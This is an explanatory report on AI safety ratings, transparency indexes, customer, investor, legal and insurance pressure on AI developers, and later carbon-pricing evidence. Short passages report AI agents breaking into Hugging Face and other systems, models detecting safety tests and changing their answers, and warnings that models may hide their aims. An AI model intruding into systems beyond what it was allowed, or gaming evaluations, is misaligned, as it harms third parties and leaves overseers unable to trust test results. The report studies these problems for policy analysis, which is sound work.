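Between December 2025 and July 2026, four companies' grades fell, one rose and three stayed the same. Some of these changes are small. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02, and one passage of the institute's report still gives the company a C+. DeepSeek's score fell much further, by more than half a point. The institute also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, which could have lowered a company's grade even if the company had changed nothing since December.

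No company scored above D+ on existential safety in the grade table, although the accompanying text gives the highest grade as C-. The top three earned their grades mostly for research and for supporting outside researchers, because the reviewers found that none had an explicit safety strategy. The same three led in risk assessment, with a C+ each. The reviewers noted that none of the nine companies had run controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

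These grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement, because the institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within an area. Suppose a company deserves an A (4.0) for its testing and an F (0) for its record of incidents. A reviewer who gives testing three-quarters of the weight would award a B (3.0), while one who gives it a quarter would award a D (1.0). Averaging seven experts' grades reduces the effect of these differences, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

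Some indicators also measure cooperation or policy views more than safety. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be controlled. A developer could handle its models carefully and still oppose that ban. The overall ranking is therefore more useful for comparing Anthropic with Mistral than OpenAI with Google DeepMind.

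### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have scored companies on how much they publish about their foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on. Their index has 100 indicators covering how a company made its model, what the model can do and how people use it. The first edition gave ten companies between 12 and 54 points. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported that one of the index's creators hoped comparing the companies would "motivate them to improve their transparency".

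| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies prepared |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports for seven, the researchers' own search for six |

Changes in the index explain part of the apparent rise and later fall in companies' openness. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, which let companies disclose information they had never published. In 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers replaced the original indicators and made several harder to satisfy. They also added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which all had low scores. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

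Some of the decline in transparency was real. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI21 Labs, which in 2024 disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model but did not do so in 2025. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven lost points. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

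The researchers scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, and all five finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid ranking very low but gain little from ranking high. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open, and one of them, IBM, scored 95. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy, or because these companies have less to hide.

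A high score, such as IBM's 95, means that a company disclosed a great deal, not that its models are safe. The indicators cover water use and the company's organisational chart as well as its risk evaluations, so only some of the disclosures help outsiders judge safety. A developer that published alarming test results in full would get the same credit for disclosure as one whose results were reassuring.

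### Did the grades change what developers did?

The strongest evidence that a score changed developers' behaviour comes from the 2024 transparency index. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. They probably would not have published this information that spring without being asked. But some disclosures required little of them. For example, several companies earned points by stating that they did not use human workers to create training data. Lower participation in 2025 suggests that part of the effect was temporary.

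The AI Safety Index is harder to credit with any improvement. Meta rose from an F to a D+ in less than two years, and the reviewers praised it for publishing a more detailed safety framework. But five of the nine companies published or expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, so Meta might have done the same without a grade. During the same period, the four highest-scoring companies weakened their promises to pause, even though the reviewers graded safety frameworks as a separate area.

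Replies to the institute's survey also make a poor test of whether companies respond to grades. The five of nine companies that answered in 2026 had the highest overall scores. Answering may have let them show good practices that nobody had seen, and companies with good practices may also be more willing to answer. Similarly, Wan and colleagues found considerably higher scores among companies that prepared their own transparency reports.

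xAI did not answer the survey, for the first time since the index began, and its grade fell from D to F. The two may be unrelated, since the reviewers also cited serious harms, including reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of children on a large scale. But a company that expects a bad grade has little reason to help the people who award it, much as companies that were going to miss their climate targets tended to stop reporting on them. The Toxics Release Inventory did not have this problem, because the law required factories to report however bad their figures were.

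### Grading models instead of documents

Both AI indexes rely largely on what companies say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also cannot assess how much a company spends on protecting its model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. For some practices, the reviewers found evidence that contradicted the documents. For example, they considered Meta's written whistleblower policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

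Testing the models themselves avoids some of this dependence. The current-harms area of the AI Safety Index already uses results from several standard safety tests, and two new scores appeared at the start of December 2026. One tracks how models behave as agents, carrying out tasks on their own. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that this score differed widely between leading models and that the worst results came from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

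Artificial Analysis scores models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests. *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes how the company combines five evaluations, one of which uses common tricks for getting around refusals. A model that refused everything would be useless, so the score also rewards answering harmless requests on the same subjects. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service. It runs open-weight models without separate safety filters, because someone misusing a model could leave them out. A business choosing a model can use this score more easily than an average of grades for governance and paperwork.

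Refusing bad requests is only a small part of safety. The first version of Artificial Analysis's safety score covers dangers such as cyberattacks, self-harm and weapons, but leaves out deception, bias and privacy. It also doesn't measure whether a developer would delay a release or prevent theft of its model. Artificial Analysis developed its list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models, and industry partners helped decide which harms to cover first. Starting with extreme harms that almost everyone condemns is easy to defend, but companies that sell models should not make the final decision on what a safety score measures.

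Outsiders have to run such tests because developers seldom publish comparable results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that developers rarely report how their frontier models perform on responsible-AI benchmarks, and that improving safety can reduce accuracy. A developer that trains a model to do well on a known list of questions may improve only what those questions test, as the carmakers strengthened only the side that the crash test hit. Scorers can make this harder by keeping some questions secret and by changing them often, as the crash testers changed their test when they moved to the passenger side.

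A model may also recognise that it is being tested, a problem crash testers do not face. OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a report from The Decoder listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news feed. Until 2015, Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly used software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers exposed the cars by measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI models would be records of how they behave in everyday use, but Wan and colleagues found that developers were especially secretive about how people use their models and what happens as a result.

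## Pressure on AI developers from customers, investors, insurers and courts

A safety score has little effect unless someone who deals with the developer acts on it. Businesses that build AI into their own products are the most likely to act, because they bear the losses when a chatbot insults a customer or gives bad advice. Investors, insurers and courts can also make carelessness expensive for developers. The strength of this pressure depends on whether the harm falls on someone who can make the developer pay for it.

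### Why competing customers pay for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety the profit motive will buy. One developer sells access to its AI to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs but sometimes causes accidents, for example by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency bears the cost of these accidents in lost reputation or fines. Events happen in this order:

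1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training, which benefits every agency.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the developer over its access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost per booking is a + b/Nᵝ, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained chatbot, b is the extra cost of accidents before any further training, N is the amount of safety data, and β measures how quickly more data prevents accidents. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the accident cost.

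An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Suppose extra training costs an agency 3, raises its profit by 4 before that cost, and reduces its rivals' combined profit by 2. The agency buys the training because it gains 1 overall, but the industry as a whole loses 1. Competing agencies therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

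The table applies Tsoy's formulas to agencies whose services are partly interchangeable (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), with β equal to 1. It shows the difference between the amount of safety data each agency aims for and each of two ideal amounts.

| Competing agencies | Compared with the best amount for industry profit | Compared with the best amount for profit and consumers together |
|---|---|---|
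| 2 | 15% more | 13% less |
| 5 | 53% more | 3% less |
| 10 | 100% more | 3% more |

The last column includes consumers' gains from lower prices but not their losses from accidents. Even ten agencies may therefore invest less than would be best for society as a whole.

The developer's incentive is weaker because it has already paid for its training when the bargaining starts. For example, training that costs the developer 30 might save each of five agencies 10 in training of their own. If each agency splits its gain equally with the developer, the developer can raise its fees by only 5 per agency, or 25 in total, so it doesn't do the training, even though the developer and agencies together would have been 20 better off. The agencies would be willing to pay more as a group, but each negotiates alone and benefits from the training whether or not it pays extra. In Tsoy's model, the developer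 always invests too little when the agencies still do some training themselves. When the developer does all the training, it may invest too little or too much, because the agencies' rivalry also raises what they will pay.

A moderate minimum standard for the developer's AI would help in the first case, but a very strict one could cut profits so much that the developer leaves the market.

Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risk from the model, which covers errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, such as toxic or unqualified answers. The main version has only one developer, so it can't show what happens when several race to release the most capable AI. Its encouraging result about competition applies to accidents that cost the buyer money, which markets are best able to prevent.

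### What buyers seem to reward

There is little evidence about what business buyers ask for. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* refers to surveys in which buyers still had trouble with reliability and security. Improving either can make AI safer, but buyers want both for their own benefit, so the surveys don't show that any buyer pays to protect other people.

Price gets at least as much attention. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes an early Anthropic investor who thought companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Quality matters too. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, which was slow growth for the company. In *Anthropic Files Its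 S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slower growth mainly to how Anthropic's models compared with rivals', and partly to problems with data retention for Fable.

Contracts also affect how much buyers care about safety. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, business customers must pay for claims that arise from their own inputs or from breaking Anthropic's usage rules, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks contracts. This is close to Tsoy's assumption that accidents cost the customer, not the developer. But Anthropic has also given some indemnities (promises to cover another party's legal losses) with no upper limit (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). An indemnity gives the developer more reason to be careful and the protected customer less reason to check the product's safety.

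### The lost Pentagon contract

In the clearest case of a customer leaving an AI developer over safety, the US government punished Anthropic for being too strict. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

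Losing its Pentagon contract evidently did not stop Anthropic from growing. The contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 1.4% of the company's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year), which was roughly $14 billion at the time, according to the news aggregator Particle News. By May, annualised revenue had reached $47 billion, and investors had put another $65 billion into the company at a valuation of about $965 billion.

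It is much harder to tell whether other customers rewarded Anthropic for refusing. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US free-app chart soon after the dispute, which suggests some sympathy. But the chart measures new downloads rather than lasting customers, and the publicity alone would have attracted some people. Demand for AI was also growing so quickly that it could have hidden the loss of many customers.

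The supply-chain designation could cost Anthropic more than losing the contract did. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company has warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

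Anthropic lost one large contract because it kept a safety restriction, which is further evidence that companies will accept a moderate loss to keep a promise. However, the buyer was a government, which could do far more damage than an ordinary customer because it could use its legal powers against the company as well as take its business elsewhere.

In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which tested whether customers would leave a careless developer. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that OpenAI's handling of the affair would probably affect the price of its initial public offering, but it did not measure any loss. A better test would compare contract renewals at OpenAI and its rivals before and after the hack, but developers keep those figures private.

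### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that its section on risks is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its ability to measure whether its models behave as intended may decline as the models learn to hide their aims.

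Anthropic also discloses more familiar legal risks, including an FTC demand for information, the rising cost of insuring its directors and officers against lawsuits, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. The settlement was large, but Anthropic now earns that much in about eight days.

A long list of risk warnings in a prospectus is weak evidence that investors are pressing for safety. Shareholders find it harder to sue a company over a risk it has disclosed, so its lawyers want to mention every risk. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. Securities law exists to protect investors, who can lose only the price of their shares, however much the company harms others.

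Investors may also push developers toward less safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) highlights a warning that extra safety testing could affect Anthropic's competitive position. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst tells investors to look for details of safety incidents, testing and monitoring, but also to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow new products. An investor could reasonably want only enough safety to avoid lawsuits.

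Shareholders will have little direct control. Mowshowitz thinks a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. This protects them from investors who want either less or more spending on safety. The founders' wealth and ability to raise money depend on the share price, so a fall in it could still influence them.

### A price charged after the harm

Courts can hold AI developers liable for harms that neither customers nor investors care about. Like any charge on harm, liability lets developers choose their own precautions, and they know their models better than a regulator does.

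Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with safety regulation in an influential 1984 article. He argued that the threat of a suit deters too little when the company cannot pay for all the harm or may never be sued.

If a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion in harm, the expected harm is $200 million a year. The developer can lose only its $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million a year. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the risk would save society $100 million a year but save the developer only $10 million, so a developer that cared only about profit would not buy it.

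The largest developers can pay substantial damages. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds on hand at $131 billion, but the company has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, and some of the money may be spent by the time a victim wins a case. No company's assets would cover the disasters that Anthropic describes in its prospectus.

People harmed by an AI system might not sue. If a harm costs each of a million people $20, none of them has much reason to hire a lawyer. If the harm takes years to appear, the evidence or the company may no longer exist. Victims may also be unable to prove which system caused the harm. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, solves the problem of small individual losses, but companies can often block class actions through their terms of use.

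An AI developer's terms of use may make it harder for users to sue in court. In November 2025 criminals attacked Mixpanel, a data analytics company that OpenAI used, and obtained data about OpenAI's users. When users and businesses sued both companies, OpenAI asked the court to send each claim to individual arbitration under its terms of use, and Mixpanel argued that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, according to the legal blog Alston Privacy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026) reports that the California user who had filed the proposed class action withdrew it in May, though he could file it again. If an AI agent harmed someone who had not accepted OpenAI's terms, the arbitration clause would be less of an obstacle.

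### The suits over the Hugging Face hack

The Hugging Face hack is an unusually good test of liability because there is little doubt whose AI was responsible. On 29 September 2026, a public-interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

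In its lawsuit, the nonprofit LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly entering Hugging Face's systems, or causing its agents to enter them, without permission. If OpenAI argues that the agents acted by themselves, LASST expects to cite a California law that has barred companies that develop or use AI from claiming that it "autonomously caused the harm" since 1 January 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

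The new law removes one defense but leaves others. LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later. OpenAI can also argue that it could not have foreseen what the agents would do. The court may first have to decide whether LASST can sue at all, because the computer crime law gives the right to sue for damages to the owner of the computers or data. LASST is an advocacy group, not the company whose systems the agents entered.

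California's own suit, filed on 16 November, avoids that last difficulty because a state can sue over harm spread too thinly for any one victim to act. The suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the rights of the community as a whole. Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI tested its technology without the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public".

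*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. To show that OpenAI should have expected it, California lists earlier incidents involving the software library RubyGems, a German site called DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In one case, agents gained administrator access to key OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer faces. If so, a court order against OpenAI alone would leave the same risk at its rivals.

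Evidence against an AI developer can be hard to get, even for a state. California's attorney general demanded documents from OpenAI in September and, according to the complaint, received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted files. A private plaintiff would have less power to get the rest.

Ordinary damages also compensate only for harm that occurred. Agents that can break into Hugging Face could perhaps have broken into a hospital, but the damages would cover only Hugging Face's losses. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a small accident shows that a developer was risking one too large to compensate. The developer would then pay for part of that larger risk while it still had the money. A court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never occurred, and no American court has yet done so for AI.

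### What an insurer can do

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has its own reasons to prevent them. It can charge careful companies less, refuse to cover careless ones, require particular safeguards, inspect companies and reject claims from those that broke their policy's conditions. It can also set a deductible, which leaves the insured company to pay the first part of any loss and so bear some of the risk. Insurers sometimes fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

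But insurance can also make companies less careful, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose courts would make the developer in the $10 million example pay for all $45 million of harm to others. Without insurance, it would adopt the measure. If an insurer covers the $45 million for a fixed premium, adopting the measure leaves the developer $5 million worse off, as it did when the developer had only made a promise. A discount of more than $5 million for companies that adopt the measure restores the incentive, but only if the insurer can tell which companies have adopted it.

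Insurance does more good when it makes a company pay for harm that liability alone would not. Suppose the law required the developer with $20 billion in assets to carry $150 billion in cover. Its insurer would expect to pay $150 million a year in claims, and the $50 million safeguard would cut that by $75 million. The insurer could offer a discount large enough to pay for the safeguard and still save money.

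### When insurance would make AI safer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) sets out two requirements for insurance to work as regulation. The first is that companies would take too little care without it, because they can't pay for the harm, expect a government rescue, are racing their rivals or are overconfident. The second is that insurers prevent more accidents than their cover encourages, which depends on the kind of company, risk and insurer, and on how insurers compete.

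Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers. Customers already punish careless sellers for small accidents and faulty products, so insurance adds less there. The agencies in Tsoy's analysis have a strong incentive to prevent those smaller accidents, which is consistent with Trout's view.

Trout thinks frontier AI meets the first requirement. Developers are racing for market share, safety research costs a lot at the start and benefits rivals who didn't pay for it, and one serious accident could ruin the whole industry's reputation. But Trout doubts that the second requirement will be met without a law. The proposed law would make the few leading developers insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own together. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned,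 because the risk would stay with the developer.

A single insurer would not have to relax its standards to keep customers from competitors. It would also see incidents at every developer and could apply the lessons to all of them. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer, which charges more for badly rated plants, works somewhat like this. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research. A mandate would enlarge the market for AI insurance, but the proposal would give the largest risks to a specialised monopoly, and it is not clear that a young insurance company would want that.

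Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity, argued in August 2025 that liability and insurance will do little for AI safety, based on the record of cyber insurance. Cyber insurers have often relied on questionnaires and known little about which safeguards prevent attacks. In earlier work with Daniel Woods, they found that lawyers managing a data breach often discourage written reports and limit what insurers see, because plaintiffs could use the same evidence in court. The threat of liability can thus deprive insurers of the information they need to make companies safer.

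Critics also point to insurers that underpriced policies to win customers, failed to coordinate or encouraged box-ticking, as Trout acknowledges. But after losses from ransomware (attacks that lock a victim's files until it pays) rose sharply around 2020, many cyber insurers raised premiums and began to require safeguards such as a second login step. Those insurers had many claims to learn from, whereas an insurer of AI catastrophes would have none, and the models would change faster than it could gather experience.

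Trout's single insurer would deal with the price competition, and a legal right to inspect would reduce the secrecy. But inspections would not show the insurer what a catastrophe is likely to cost or which tests predict one. A mutual would also be run by the companies it inspects. That arrangement worked in the nuclear industry, where a powerful regulator backed it. The sceptics' case is therefore stronger against existing insurance than against the kind Trout proposes, which nobody has tried.

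### What insurers cover now

Some insurers are declining to cover AI risks instead of using premiums to reduce them. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude harm caused by generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader clause for some of its policies, excluding claims related to almost any use of AI.

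An insurance exclusion may make a business more careful, since it has to pay for its own accidents. But then no insurer inspects the business or rewards it for improving, and a victim may collect nothing if the business fails.

Other insurers sell policies designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from chatbot errors through the company Armilla. Trout's employer audits AI agents against its own standard before insuring them, which could make the products safer. These policies mostly cover ordinary mistakes by AI products, for which Trout thinks insurance is least useful.

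Anthropic doubts that catastrophic AI risk is insurable. It has said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic AI-related incident, and it told investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover one (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. An insurer pays for a loss only up to the policy's limit. If the developer with the 1-in-1,000 risk of a $200 billion disaster carried $300 million in cover, halving the risk would save its insurer an average of $150,000 a year. That might pay for one inspector, but not for a premium discount large enough to persuade the developer to buy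 a $50 million safeguard.

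## Carbon pricing: how much emissions fell

Courts can make a company pay for harm only if someone traces the harm to that company. A carbon price avoids this problem by charging companies for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit, regardless of whom the warming harms. Finland introduced the first carbon tax in 1990, and governments have since adopted dozens of taxes and permit markets. Economists can therefore compare companies that faced a price with similar companies that didn't.

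### How a price finds the cheapest cuts

A carbon tax fixes the price of emitting a tonne and lets companies decide how much to emit. In a permit market, or cap-and-trade scheme, the government caps companies' total emissions, issues a permit for each tonne and lets companies trade the permits, so supply and demand set the price.

The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which started in 2005, was the first large market for greenhouse gas permits. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) describes the system as covering more than 12,000 power and manufacturing plants in 31 countries. Each year a plant must hand in one permit for every tonne it has emitted. Most manufacturers received their permits free in the early years, but they still had a reason to cut emissions because they could sell the permits they didn't use.

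Suppose two plants each emit 100,000 tonnes a year, and the government wants to cut the total by 60,000. The first plant can cut up to 60,000 tonnes at $20 a tonne by replacing its old boilers. The second would have to rebuild its furnaces, which costs $80 a tonne. The table compares five policies.

| Policy | First plant cuts | Second plant cuts | Cost of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that each plant must cut 30,000 tonnes | 30,000 | 30,000 | $3.0 million |
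| Tax of $50 a tonne | 60,000 | 0 | $1.2 million |
| Cap of 140,000 permits | 60,000 | 0 | $1.2 million |
| Tax of $10 a tonne | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Cap of 220,000 permits | 0 | 0 | $0 |

The $50 tax achieves the same reduction as the rule for less than half the cost, because only the plant that can cut emissions cheaply does so, while the other pays the tax. A regulator could order the same result only if it knew each plant's costs, which companies have a reason to exaggerate.

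Permit trading leads to the same cuts. If the government gives each plant 70,000 permits and permits trade at $50 each, the first plant spends $1.2 million on its boilers, sells its 30,000 spare permits for $1.5 million and ends up $300,000 ahead. The second plant pays $1.5 million for those permits, which is less than the $2.4 million it would have spent on cutting 30,000 tonnes itself.

With a tax of $10 a tonne, the plants pay the government $2 million a year and emit as much as before. Even $50 may be too low. If each tonne does $100 of harm, the second plant's cuts are worth their cost of $80 a tonne, but the plant won't make them until the tax exceeds $80.

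The tax and the cap have different effects when the government is wrong about costs. If the first plant's cuts turned out to cost $60 a tonne, a $50 tax would achieve no reduction, while a cap of 140,000 would still achieve the full reduction but push the permit price above $60.

The European market started with a cap that was too loose. Permit prices rose above €30, then halved in April 2006 when evidence emerged that companies had more permits than they needed. Companies couldn't save permits for the next phase, which began in 2008, and by the end of 2007 the permits were almost worthless.

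### What 80 evaluations found

The largest review of the evidence is *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, by Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024). They searched 16,748 articles, using software to rank them by relevance, and found 80 with estimates of how a carbon price had affected emissions. The 80 articles gave 483 estimates for 21 schemes. Each estimate compares actual emissions with what they would probably have been without the price. A 10% reduction therefore means that emissions were 10% below that level throughout the period studied, not that they fell by a further 10% every year.

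Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found that introducing a carbon price reduced emissions by 10.4% on average. At least 17 of the schemes they studied produced statistically significant reductions, of between 5% and 21%. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results, and correcting for this publication bias lowered the average to 6.8% and the range to between 4% and 15%.

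The table gives the uncorrected estimates for four of the best-known schemes, with average prices in 2010 dollars for the years studied.

| Scheme | Main sectors covered | Average price per tonne | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, north-eastern US | Power stations | $3 | 21% |
| Eight Chinese pilot markets | Mostly industry, some power and transport | Under $8 | 13.1% |
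| EU Emissions Trading System | Power, manufacturing, aviation | $20 | 7.3% |
| British Columbia carbon tax | Industry, power, transport, buildings | $18 | 5.4% |

The two schemes with the lowest carbon prices show the largest reductions, which seems to contradict the idea that higher prices cut emissions more. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues attribute much of this to differences between places. Cutting emissions costs less in China, and companies there paid lower energy taxes to begin with, so a small new charge could matter more. Introducing a price may also have convinced companies that the government was serious about emissions. In the United States, cheap shale gas arrived at about the same time as the regional scheme. A small charge on carbon may have been enough to make power companies switch from coal to gas, but cheap gas may also have caused some of the cuts that the studies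 attribute to the carbon price.

Within a single country, a higher price should still lead to larger cuts. Earlier reviews of fuel use, which Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues cite, found that a 1% rise in the price of a fuel reduces its use by 0.31% to 0.85% in the long run. A carbon price of $20 adds about 5 cents to a litre of petrol. If petrol costs $1.50, that is a rise of about 3%, which would reduce petrol use by only 1% to 3%. The same $20 adds nearly $50 to the cost of burning a tonne of coal, a rise of roughly 50% if the coal costs $100, so a power company has much more reason to respond than a driver.

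Studies that followed schemes for longer found larger reductions, perhaps because companies need time to replace equipment. The evidence on high prices is limited because fewer than ten of the studies covered schemes with an average price above $30, and the search ended in March 2022, too early to include much of the recent rise in European prices. More than 50 schemes had no evaluation.

### The dispute over statistical power

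*The Power of Carbon Pricing* (Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues, April 2026) argued that the evidence was too weak to support such confident conclusions. Its main objection concerns statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

Suppose a carbon price cuts emissions by 5%, but weather, fuel prices and the state of the economy give a study's estimate a typical random error of 5 percentage points. By the usual standard, an estimated reduction is statistically significant only if it is above about 9.8%. About five out of six studies would fail to detect the effect, and the rest would report reductions averaging more than 12%, over twice the true figure. If journals mostly publish significant results, readers will think the policy works better than it does. To detect the 5% cut four times out of five, the conventional minimum for adequate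 statistical power, a study would need a random error of about 1.8 points.

Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues knew about this problem. They rated each study's risk of bias, for example from a poorly chosen comparison group, and checked its statistical power. They applied the two tests separately in the main article and reported the combined results only in a supplement. Piseddu and colleagues argue that an estimate should have to pass both. When they applied both tests, the number of schemes with significant reductions fell from 17 to 13.

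A study's statistical power also depends on the size of the true effect. The original analysis assumed an effect of 10.4%, the average of all the estimates, which is probably too high because publication bias inflates it. The median price in the sample was only $12 a tonne, and Piseddu and colleagues doubt that such a low price would usually cut emissions that much. If the true effect were half as large, the share of estimates with adequate power would fall from 34% to 14%.

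Finally, they judged each study's power by the average effect found for its own scheme. Only 91 of the 483 estimates passed both tests, and only nine schemes still showed significant reductions: the eight Chinese pilots and the one in the north-eastern United States. The Chinese pilots share a single pooled estimate, so nine schemes is less evidence than it may sound. Piseddu and colleagues consider both settings unusual, for the same reasons as Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues, and think the results are a poor guide to what a carbon price would do elsewhere.

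The comment does not show that carbon pricing fails, because removing a weak study only reduces the evidence of an effect. In the example above, most studies of a policy that cut emissions by 5% would find no statistically significant effect. Piseddu and colleagues also note that such noisy data cannot support a claim that pricing is ineffective.

The last test is also harder for schemes with modest effects to pass. A study of the Chinese pilots, where the average estimated cut is 13.1%, has adequate power with a random error of up to about 4.7 points. A study of British Columbia's tax, where the average is 5.4%, needs an error below about 1.9 points. The test therefore partly selects for schemes with large estimates, and it could easily exclude one that really cut emissions by 5%.

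Piseddu and colleagues have a stronger case when they object to the publicity. *Carbon pricing works*, the press release from PIK, a climate research institute in Potsdam, presented the matter as settled, although it also called for better studies and noted that the results didn't cover the recent rise in prices. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the comment.

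The corrected average reduction of 6.8% summarises the evidence better than 10.4%, but the results for most individual schemes are too uncertain to rely on. Carbon pricing still has a better record than the voluntary programmes with comparable evidence. The more careful studies of Responsible Care and the banks' net-zero alliance found no reduction.

### French factories under the European market

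Studies of individual companies can avoid some of the noise in national figures. Colmer and colleagues used records of the fuel that French manufacturers burned between 1996 and 2012 to calculate emissions before and after the European carbon market began. The records also covered companies outside the market, whose emissions most countries had no data on.

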